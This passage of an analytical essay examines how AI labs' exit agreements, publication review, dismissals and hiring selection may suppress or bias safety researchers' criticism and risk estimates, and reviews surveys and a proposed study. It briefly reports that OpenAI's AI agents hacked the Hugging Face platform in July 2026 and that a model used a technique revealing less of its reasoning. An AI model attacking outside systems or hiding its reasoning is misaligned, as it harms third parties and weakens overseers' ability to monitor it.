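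McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. A critic replied that the ones he had seen plainly forbade any mention of them. McCandlish then clarified that everyone could now talk about having signed, whatever their agreement had required. Like OpenAI, Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements.

Anthropic put much less pressure on people than OpenAI did, because Nanda could have refused and lost only a payment he had not yet earned. The effect on outsiders was similar, though, because until Nanda spoke, anyone who noticed that he hadn't criticised Anthropic couldn't have known that he had promised not to.

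### The complaint to the securities regulator

By then, OpenAI's agreements were the subject of a formal complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed the complaint, and that a letter of 1 July 2024 on their behalf urged the SEC's chair to act. SEC rules forbid anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to obstruct a report to the agency.

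Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa obtained a copy of the letter and wrote to OpenAI that its agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures. He also cited an open letter from June in which current and former lab staff asked for more freedom to warn the public.

The General Release only partly supports this concern. It expressly allowed former employees to give information to any federal or state agency, but made them give up any money they might receive for doing so. The SEC rewards people whose information leads to large penalties, and in 2016 it fined two other companies over severance agreements that waived such rewards. A former employee who had already risked her equity could still report OpenAI, but would have had less reason to. The complaint also covered other agreements, including those that staff signed on joining, so the release alone can't show whether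 the complaint was justified.

### What the law protects in late 2026

California and the European Union have rules in force to protect people who report dangers from AI. Members of the US Congress have proposed a federal bill with the same aim, but it has not become law.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
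| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, before Congress since May 2025 | Employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal agencies, Congress, or a manager |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of its AI Act from August 2026 | Workers, including former staff, job applicants and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions |

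SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing these disclosures or preventing them by contract. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell people who use it how they are responding to the report.

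Many safety researchers would qualify for protection, but an engineer on a product team who saw the same danger might not. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation. That law won't help the engineer much if the danger is real but the lab has broken no rule.

Grassley introduced the federal bill, which would protect many more people. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, and no employment contract or arbitration clause could remove these rights. The bill would also cover more kinds of problems than California's law, including a failure to respond to a danger, even if nobody could connect it to 50 casualties.

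The EU directive is the only one of the three that protects some public disclosures. A worker may go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report that a lab had skipped a required assessment. The directive operates through the national laws of EU countries, so it may be of little help to someone who works for the same lab in San Francisco.

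None of these measures protects criticism in general. A researcher who finds that their lab is about to release a model that could help someone cause mass deaths can tell California's attorney general, despite any agreement they have signed. But if they tell a journalist that they put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent and think their lab is moving too fast, they are not reporting a breach or a specific danger. If they are still under a non-disparagement agreement, they must get the lab to release them or risk a court or arbitrator enforcing it.

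## Approval of public statements and fear of reprisal

A lab can influence what its current staff say even without an exit contract. It can forbid them to talk to journalists without permission, and it can read their papers and posts before they publish them. Managers also decide who gets a promotion, an interesting project or enough computing power for an experiment. A researcher who depends on those decisions may drop a criticism before anyone at the lab has seen it.

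Suppose the staff of one lab have 100 criticisms they would like to publish this year. They expect trouble over 60 of them and never write those down. They submit the other 40 for approval, and the reviewers block two and ask for softer wording in eight. The lab can truthfully say that it blocked only 5 per cent of submissions, even though 62 of the 100 criticisms never appeared and eight appeared in a weaker form.

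One story about a colleague who missed a promotion after an awkward blog post can deter dozens of people from criticizing the lab, including some whose managers would have welcomed the criticism. In this example, staff stay silent mostly because they expect reprisal, and they may have misjudged the danger. Outsiders rarely hear about the milder penalties, because a manager can usually give an ordinary reason for a poor rating or a dull assignment. The known cases are mostly dismissals and disputed papers.

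### Hao's investigation of OpenAI

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published an article on OpenAI in MIT Technology Review, based on three days at the company's office and nearly three dozen interviews. The forum thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* quotes its central passage. Many current and former employees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. Hao concluded from their accounts that the company was obsessed with secrecy, its image and employee loyalty.

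Someone who breaks a rule against talking to the press needs anonymity even if she has only praise for her employer, so fear of retaliation is better evidence that staff held back criticism. Such fear doesn't show that OpenAI had retaliated against anyone. Hao also interviewed collaborators, friends and other experts, so the number of interviews doesn't indicate how many employees were afraid.

*OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (The Next Web, 2020) reported a finding that OpenAI tied pay to how well employees adhered to its Charter. This could silence staff or encourage them to speak, depending on who judged their adherence. The Charter commits OpenAI to benefiting humanity, so a manager could reward someone for objecting to a reckless launch, but a manager who thought the mission required a united front could mark the same person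 down.

OpenAI staff could evidently disagree on some subjects. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reports that they voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that their answers differed widely. But a vote among colleagues about a date carries little risk, and it doesn't show how managers would react to a complaint published in a newspaper.

OpenAI responded to the article by refusing to speak to Hao for three years, according to The Nation (2025). Its communications team later withdrew an invitation for her to interview employees at its headquarters. A company may fairly avoid a journalist it considers biased, but employees thinking of talking to her could see how OpenAI treated unwelcome coverage.

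That employee might also have worried about outsiders' reactions. In the forum thread, one person advised against trusting Hao in future. Another quoted the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, a past critic of OpenAI, who thought the article had the tone of a hit piece without a revelation to justify it. Others found its main criticisms reasonable, especially the point that a company called OpenAI should expect people to want openness.

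Four years later, all the current and former employees who spoke to Fortune (2024) about turmoil at OpenAI also asked for anonymity, this time because they feared breaching non-disclosure clauses. OpenAI disagreed with many of the article's characterisations.

### Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell

The best-documented conflict of these years over a critical paper took place at Google. Timnit Gebru co-led its Ethical AI team, which studied present-day harms such as discrimination. Other researchers envied the team for critical work that often challenged mainstream practice, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), so Google had tolerated a good deal of criticism before. In 2020 Gebru, four Google colleagues and two outside collaborators wrote a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Google told her to retract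 it or remove its employees' names, according to Screenshot Media's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?*

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from Gebru to colleagues and a later one from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. By her account, the policy staff only asked her for updates for two months. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper within days. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not supposed to know who had written them. She sent a detailed reply and got the same order again.

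Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers then found that it ignored later research on making large models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru demanded the names of everyone he and a colleague had consulted, and said that otherwise she would agree on an end date and leave Google. He called her departure a resignation, but Gebru said that Google had fired her.

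The two accounts are compatible in many ways. Gebru may have given informal notice months ahead and still missed the deadline for formal review. In both accounts, Google stopped the paper and kept the reviewers' names from her. The missing research Dean described was a reason to ask for additions, but it is harder to see why it required a retraction. Google could reply that a paper with its name on it should meet the company's standard before going to a conference. It would help to know how many other papers reached the reviewers a day before a deadline, and how many of those Google withdrew.

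Gebru believed that Google meant her dismissal as a warning to other staff. If so, the warning failed at first, because within two days more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). But signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, so the letter can't show how free individual researchers felt to write about Google's products afterwards.

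Staff had another reason to be nervous. On the day Gebru left, the US National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally dismissing workers who had helped organise two protests, and of using "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism" (Fortune, 2020). This was an accusation, not a ruling, and Google had not commented on it publicly.

Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, in February 2021. It had locked her out of her account the month before, after she reportedly used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that the company had mistreated Gebru. The company said its review found that she had broken its conduct and security rules several times, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about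 Gebru's dismissal.

Both explanations could be true. An employee who collects evidence against her employer will often have to copy internal documents, which may well break a rule. To tell whether Google punished the breach or the criticism, we would have to know how it treated employees who moved similar files but had not criticized the company.

### What a reviewed post can show

Companies can influence a text by reviewing it, without blocking it. Hilton's 2022 post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, is a useful example because he disclosed that Altman and Murati had seen a draft. He also thanked several other people for feedback, including Leike and Kokotajlo, who later criticized the company. The published post included Hilton's opinion that OpenAI should focus more on alignment.

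The two executives therefore let through at least one criticism, though a mild one. A company may gain from letting employees publish mild criticism, because readers will think better of a lab that tolerates disagreement. The post can't show whether Altman and Murati would have accepted a harsher opinion, such as that OpenAI should stop training larger models.

Comparing Hilton's draft with the final version would show any changes the company's leaders asked for, but not whether he left anything out because he knew they would read it. He may have just wanted them to correct his facts, which is a sensible reason to share a draft. Carlsmith may have had an equally ordinary reason for sharing his post with Anthropic's communications staff. Readers can at least take a review into account when an author mentions it.

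### Research that reflects badly on the company

Review matters more when a researcher's findings could hurt sales or invite regulation. In August 2024 Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks at OpenAI (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*). He said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence on what the company considered appropriate to publish. He had seen the process as an employee, but he gave no example of a blocked paper, so readers couldn't check whether one was blocked for scientific or commercial reasons.

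Wired reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI.

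OpenAI said it had widened the scope of the team's work. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that a company putting AI into the world should also build solutions to the problems it identified. This is reasonable as a general policy, but if it means that a finding about job losses has to wait until OpenAI can offer something to the people who lose their jobs, the public will learn about the problem late. This could happen even if nobody fears reprisal, because managers can assign economists to other questions.

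### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its "superalignment" team, which was meant to work out how to control superintelligent AI. The company said he had leaked confidential information. According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft of its technical secrets, and had sent it to some board members after a major security incident.

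Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI's human resources department gave him an official warning for this and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports that the company later questioned him about his views on safety and the superalignment team's loyalty. OpenAI also searched his digital files. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had checked for sensitive information before sharing. The company objected to a planning horizon in the document, though he thought Altman regularly said similar things in public.

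The other complaints were that Aschenbrenner had spoken to a think tank and had told a friend in a private message that AGI would probably become a government project. He claimed that this was within OpenAI's norms and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed it. Mowshowitz argued that if this account was true and complete, the charge of leaking was at best a pretext.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company shared Aschenbrenner's commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work. That reply doesn't address the memo or the warning. Still, the only detailed account is Aschenbrenner's, and OpenAI may have known of a more serious breach that it chose not to discuss. His colleagues' confirmation is the most useful part of his case because it bears on whether OpenAI normally punished this kind of sharing.

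Sherry reported in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that lab employees made two requests of companies in an open letter in June 2024. They asked companies to support open criticism as long as it protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels had failed. A company could have accepted both requests and still dismissed Aschenbrenner, because the dispute was about whether his document contained anything secret.

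### The dismissals of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all voiced alarm in public while they worked there. Mowshowitz quotes Balesni's estimate that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak had posted that he was quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so.

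That July, OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examine its records of the attack and made Korbak their technical contact. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI then began looking for the source of the leak.

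The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher who had worked on the inquiry, of passing on secrets. They asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI dismissed them. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). In it, Greenblatt denied being the source, and the three denied sharing secrets with anyone outside the company.

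Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible. According to KJZZ, the company told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. None of the three received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

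OpenAI answered that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. In its statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to stay forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It gave few details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It said that the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for its decision, and that it had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

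Public criticism alone is unlikely to explain why OpenAI chose these three, because more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for a slowdown. Balesni and Korbak's close work with outsiders sets them apart more clearly, but it fits both accounts, because it gave them more opportunities to mishandle secrets and also to annoy managers who wanted to limit what outside investigators saw. OpenAI also questioned other employees. The researchers' account would be more convincing if some of those employees had used the same app in the same way and kept their jobs.

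The effect on colleagues doesn't depend on which account is true. Someone who knows that Korbak lost his job over a particular message can avoid sending similar ones, but someone who doesn't know this may stop talking to outside safety researchers altogether. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid of such conversations and of raising safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from a man in a dispute with the company, but such fear is to be expected after an unexplained dismissal.

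In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz said that OpenAI would have said so regardless, and that staff wouldn't believe it until they saw other outspoken colleagues keep their jobs and prospects. On 31 October, Ana Maria Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) that 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

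### Permission to speak to assessors

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its safety work from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, said that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to additional people and that it expects the partnerships to deepen, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

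An unapproved employee who has noticed a problem can't discuss it with an assessor in confidence. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

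Under a different arrangement with METR, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model design. The limits apply to subjects rather than to particular employees, so anyone at the company can work out in advance what they may say.

### How often employers punish whistleblowers

The best-known figure on reprisals comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 per cent of the cases where a named employee exposed the fraud, that person reported losing their job, resigning under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed.

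The 82 per cent figure describes people who exposed serious fraud, so it shouldn't be applied to every employee who complains. Suppose 1,000 people raise concerns at work, and 50 of those concerns turn into major fraud cases. If 82 per cent of the 50 suffer reprisals, that is 41 people. The overall rate is 4.1 per cent if nobody else suffers reprisals, and about 23 per cent if a fifth of the other 950 do. A researcher deciding whether to speak has mostly heard about the major fraud cases, so she may expect a rate closer to 82 per cent.

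Lab employees also differ from these whistleblowers in what they allege. In most fraud cases, the whistleblower accuses executives of breaking the law, which gives those executives strong reasons to retaliate. A researcher who calls a legal product launch reckless threatens her managers less, but she also has less legal protection.

Labs also have a reason not to retaliate against critics. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that labs fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. That fear should deter labs from publicly firing popular researchers more than from quietly penalizing critics, since few potential recruits will hear that a critic was given a worse project.

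## Whether lab employment changes risk estimates

Fear of reprisal can keep researchers quiet without changing their minds, so public statements are a poor guide to what lab staff believe. Confidential risk estimates are a better guide. But even if lab staff answered a survey honestly and were less worried than outsiders, their jobs might not be the reason.

### How selection can imitate co-option

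Suppose that in a pool of 100 safety researchers, half put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and half at 40 per cent. If a lab hires 40 of the less worried researchers and 20 of the more worried, the average estimate among its hires is 20 per cent on their first day, compared with 25 per cent for the pool.

Worried people may also find it harder to stay. Suppose 30 per cent of them leave each year, compared with 10 per cent of their calmer colleagues. After two years the lab has about 32 of the less worried people and 10 of the more worried, and its average is about 17 per cent:

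(32.4 × 10 + 9.8 × 40) / (32.4 + 9.8) ≈ 17

Nobody has changed their mind, but someone who surveyed the lab at the start and again two years later would see the average fall by three points and might well attribute the fall to the lab's culture. A survey of the people who had left would give an average of about 27 per cent, which could wrongly suggest that leaving had raised their estimates. The 40 researchers whom the lab never hired would average 32.5 per cent, nearly twice the figure for current staff.

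Selection can also hide a real change. People often take safety jobs because they are worried, so a lab's safety team might start with an average risk estimate of 40 per cent in a field that averages 25. If working at the lab then lowered the team's average by 15 points, a survey would find no difference between insiders and outsiders.

### Who left OpenAI for Anthropic

The departures from OpenAI around the end of 2020 could have had this kind of effect on two labs. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy, and they founded Anthropic. If the people who left were more worried about AI risk than those who stayed, the average level of worry fell at OpenAI and started high at Anthropic.

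Suppose the lab in the example had split on its first day, when 40 people put the risk at 10 per cent and 20 put it at 40 per cent. If 12 of the more worried people left to found a rival, the old lab's average would drop from 20 to 15 per cent and the new lab's would be 40, though nobody had changed their estimate. An outsider might mistake this gap for an effect of working at the labs, with the old one making its staff complacent and the new one keeping them alert.

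People disagreed about whether OpenAI's split looked like this. In his August 2022 post, Jacob Hilton called it a misconception that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He wrote that, apart from researchers studying how models work internally, the main alignment group at the time of the split was a team of seven, of whom four still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Howie Lempel of 80,000 Hours gave competing accounts of who had left.

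The size of OpenAI's loss depends on who counts as a safety person. Hilton's count leaves out managers, policy staff and Chris Olah, whose research on the inner workings of models was safety work by most definitions. Including them would make the loss look much larger. But several of Anthropic's founders had also helped build GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable language model at the time, so a count of everyone who left would include people who had worked mainly on capabilities.

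Hilton knew the people involved and had been at OpenAI during the split, while Habryka and Lempel were outsiders. But Hilton was still an employee when he wrote the post. He added that his figures weren't meant to give a complete picture of the split, which was too complicated to explain there. Even a complete list of names would show only who left, but the argument about selection depends on how worried each person was.

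### Bensinger's survey of 2021

A few months after the split, Rob Bensinger, a researcher at MIRI, sent about 117 people working on long-term AI risk a two-question survey asking for their estimates (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He directly contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on to suitable staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two academic centres, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Forty-four people replied, or about 38 per cent.

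Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the second about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The average answer was about 30 per cent for the first question (median 20) and about 40 per cent for the second (median 30).

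Bensinger later broke down the answers to the second question by employer, in a comment on the results:

| Group | People | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named | 17 | 45% | 35% |

OpenAI's staff were far less worried than MIRI's. Compared with the wider group of 22, their mean level of worry was slightly lower and their median was the same. MIRI is also an unusual benchmark, because its researchers were known for believing the problem was extremely difficult. The gap between the two organisations could be entirely due to the kind of people each attracted.

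The OpenAI group must have been small, since the 22 people were spread over four organisations. Three people answering 6, 26 and 30 per cent, for example, would produce the reported mean and median. If the person at 6 per cent had been replaced by a colleague who answered 60, the mean would have been 39 per cent, and the OpenAI group would have looked more worried than the rest. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, so the survey contains no identifiable estimate from one of the two largest labs of the time.

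We also can't compare OpenAI's staff with the people who had just left, because Bensinger's breakdown has no separate figure for the leavers, though he made a point of contacting them. They may be among the 17 people who named no employer, whose average risk estimate was more than twice that of OpenAI's staff. We would expect this gap if worried people had left or if leaving had made people franker, but the 17 could equally have worked anywhere.

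The wording was also ambiguous. One person who answered 50 per cent to the second question added that on the most plausible narrow reading, the answer would be "more like 15%". That 35-point difference is much larger than the difference between OpenAI and the group of 22. Respondents also knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI and took the risk seriously, which may have influenced who replied and what they said. He removed their names before publishing the answers, so at least some OpenAI employees may have known that he would see their names.

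In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two academic centres would put more than 10 per cent on a claim close to his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 eligible respondents (58 per cent) did. He thought that shifts in the field since 2017 explained part of the shortfall, though he also came to doubt his original estimate. The field can shift without anyone changing their mind. If 20 calmer newcomers joined 20 worried researchers, for example, the proportion who were worried would halve.

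Another survey from the same period covered researchers outside the AI labs. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) contacted 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. The organisations they listed included neither OpenAI nor DeepMind. Respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23 per cent, and the median was 10 per cent.

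The OpenAI staff in one survey gave nearly the same average estimate as these outsiders in the other, and a higher median. This is weak evidence against a large gap, because the surveys asked different questions. Clarke and colleagues included deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the estimates. But their respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which may have suggested that a low answer was normal, whereas Bensinger asked for a number.

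### The AI Impacts surveys

Much larger surveys exist, but they cover AI researchers in general. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning venues. According to its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, earlier rounds had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 results appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

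In 2023, 1,321 people received one version of a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent.

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people, and 2,052 (about 10 per cent) responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median probability had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question combined, 26 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 25 per cent.

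These headline figures combine all respondents, so they can't show whether lab employees differ from other researchers. According to the survey report, staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. The labs' secrecy therefore makes it harder both to survey their employees and to check their research.

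Dividing respondents into industry and academia would help only a little, because industry includes people who build recommendation systems for shops and academia includes professors who spend two days a week at Google DeepMind. A useful breakdown would list the large labs by name, separate safety from capabilities work, and record how long each person had been employed. With a response rate of 10 per cent, the analysis would also need to check whether worried lab staff were more or less likely to reply than calm ones.

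The AI Impacts surveys provide a rough baseline for changes in lab employees' estimates. The median risk estimate among published AI researchers doubled between 2023 and the end of 2024, so a lab employee whose estimate stayed at 20 per cent over that period became less worried relative to the field. The baseline is only rough because each survey drew a new sample, and the 2024 respondents may have been more worried all along.

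### Expert surveys and interviews since 2025

More recent work has the same gap. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey about using research on humans in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly at a conference and through its authors' professional networks, and it acknowledges that industry researchers were underrepresented relative to their influence. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere. It was designed to produce precise forecasts of AI's progress and effects, not to compare lab staff with outsiders.

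Several current and former lab employees have publicly estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 per cent with no time limit.

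Irving was one of 12 current and former lab employees interviewed for a series that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. Neel Nanda, who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind, gave a risk estimate of at least 10 per cent in the series and called it absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

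These figures show that people can work at a lab and still believe that AI may well kill everyone. They don't give a typical estimate for lab staff, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and said that those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview and that safety teams were overrepresented. At the time of the report, it had published 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed. The figures also don't show whether anyone's estimate changed after they joined a lab. Williams, for example, might have said 20 or 90 per cent before he joined OpenAI.

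*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how far a self-selected group can differ from the field. It reports a survey of people who attended a public event at Harvard, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the audience's average risk estimate was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The surveys differed in wording and date, but much of the gap probably arose because people who fear AI are more likely to attend an event about it. The researchers could still study the event's effect because they asked for people's views both before and after it.

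### A study that could separate the causes

The same approach would work for jobs. Researchers would ask a large group of people for their estimates in private, before any of them had an offer from a lab, and ask again two years later. Suppose those who joined a lab went from 25 per cent to 15, while similar people who stayed outside went from 25 to 20. The estimated effect of joining is the first change minus the second:

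(15 − 25) − (20 − 25) = −5 percentage points

Over the two years, the researchers who joined a lab became less worried by ten points, and the outsiders became less worried by five. Both groups read the same papers and used the same public models, which could explain the outsiders' change. Subtracting that change leaves five points that joining a lab might explain. Without the outsiders for comparison, all ten points would appear to come from the job.

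The method assumes that the two groups' risk estimates were changing at the same rate beforehand. A researcher whose estimate is already falling may be more likely to apply to a lab, and her estimate would have kept falling wherever she worked. Surveying everyone several times before the job offers arrive would reveal such a trend. The best comparison group would be people who wanted the job but didn't get it for a reason unrelated to their views on risk, such as a hiring freeze or a visa problem. People who turned down a lab because its work worried them would be a poor comparison group, even if they started with the same estimates as those who joined.

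The study would also have to keep following people who leave. If it dropped them, the average risk estimate could fall only because more worried staff had left, as in the lab whose average fell from 20 to 17 per cent. Ideally, the study would also record why each person left.

Finding enough participants may be the hardest part. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two-thirds of people fall within 15 points of their group's average change. With 30 people in each group, an estimated effect of −5 points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −13 to +3, which includes no effect. The study would need around 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of that size. Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers in 2022, so a study then would have needed several labs and several years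 of recruits. It would be easier now that the labs are much larger.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide some of the data. If 5 per cent of its 339 experts took lab jobs in a year, that would give about 17 people whose forecasts from before they applied are on record. That is too few for a firm answer, but it would be more than anyone has published so far.

### Why inside information would still be a problem

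Even if the study found a reliable five-point difference, it might reflect learning rather than co-option, because lab staff may see some results a year before the comparison group does.

If outsiders also lowered their estimates to 15 per cent once the lab published those results, the staff had probably just seen them earlier. But if outsiders stayed at 20 per cent, the reason would be unclear. The staff might have given the results too much weight, outsiders might distrust anything the lab publishes, or the paper might not convey everything the staff learned from months of experiments.

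A better check would include people who see confidential results without working for the lab, such as the outside assessors whom OpenAI and Anthropic have let in. Suppose all three groups started with a risk estimate of 25 per cent, and staff then dropped to 15, assessors to 17 and ordinary outsiders to 20. Access to information could explain three of the five points between staff and ordinary outsiders, leaving two for colleagues, money or anything else about employment. But assessors need the lab's goodwill to keep their access, so some of their three points might have the same causes as the other two.

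Finding no difference between lab staff and outsiders wouldn't rule out bias from working at a lab either. Staff might see alarming results that should raise their risk estimates by five points, while their colleagues' calm lowers those estimates by the same amount. Their estimates would then match the outsiders' when they should have been higher.

A single probability can also hide changes that offset each other. A new employee might come to believe that very powerful AI will arrive much sooner, and be easier to control, than she had thought. Experts outside the labs tend to expect slower progress than the labs' leaders, as Portfolio notes in describing the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The study should therefore ask separately when powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to make safe, and how careful the person's own lab is. Researchers' incentives are strongest on the last two questions.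 If their answers to those moved towards the employer's position while their answers on timing followed the evidence, co-option would be a more likely explanation than learning.

### Habryka's claim about the whole field

All these comparisons assume that people outside the labs form their views independently, but Habryka argued in 2026 that they largely don't. He said the field's general sense of how hard alignment is, and of whether the world is on course to build superintelligence safely, follows from the leading labs' incentives, because more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, now work at those labs.

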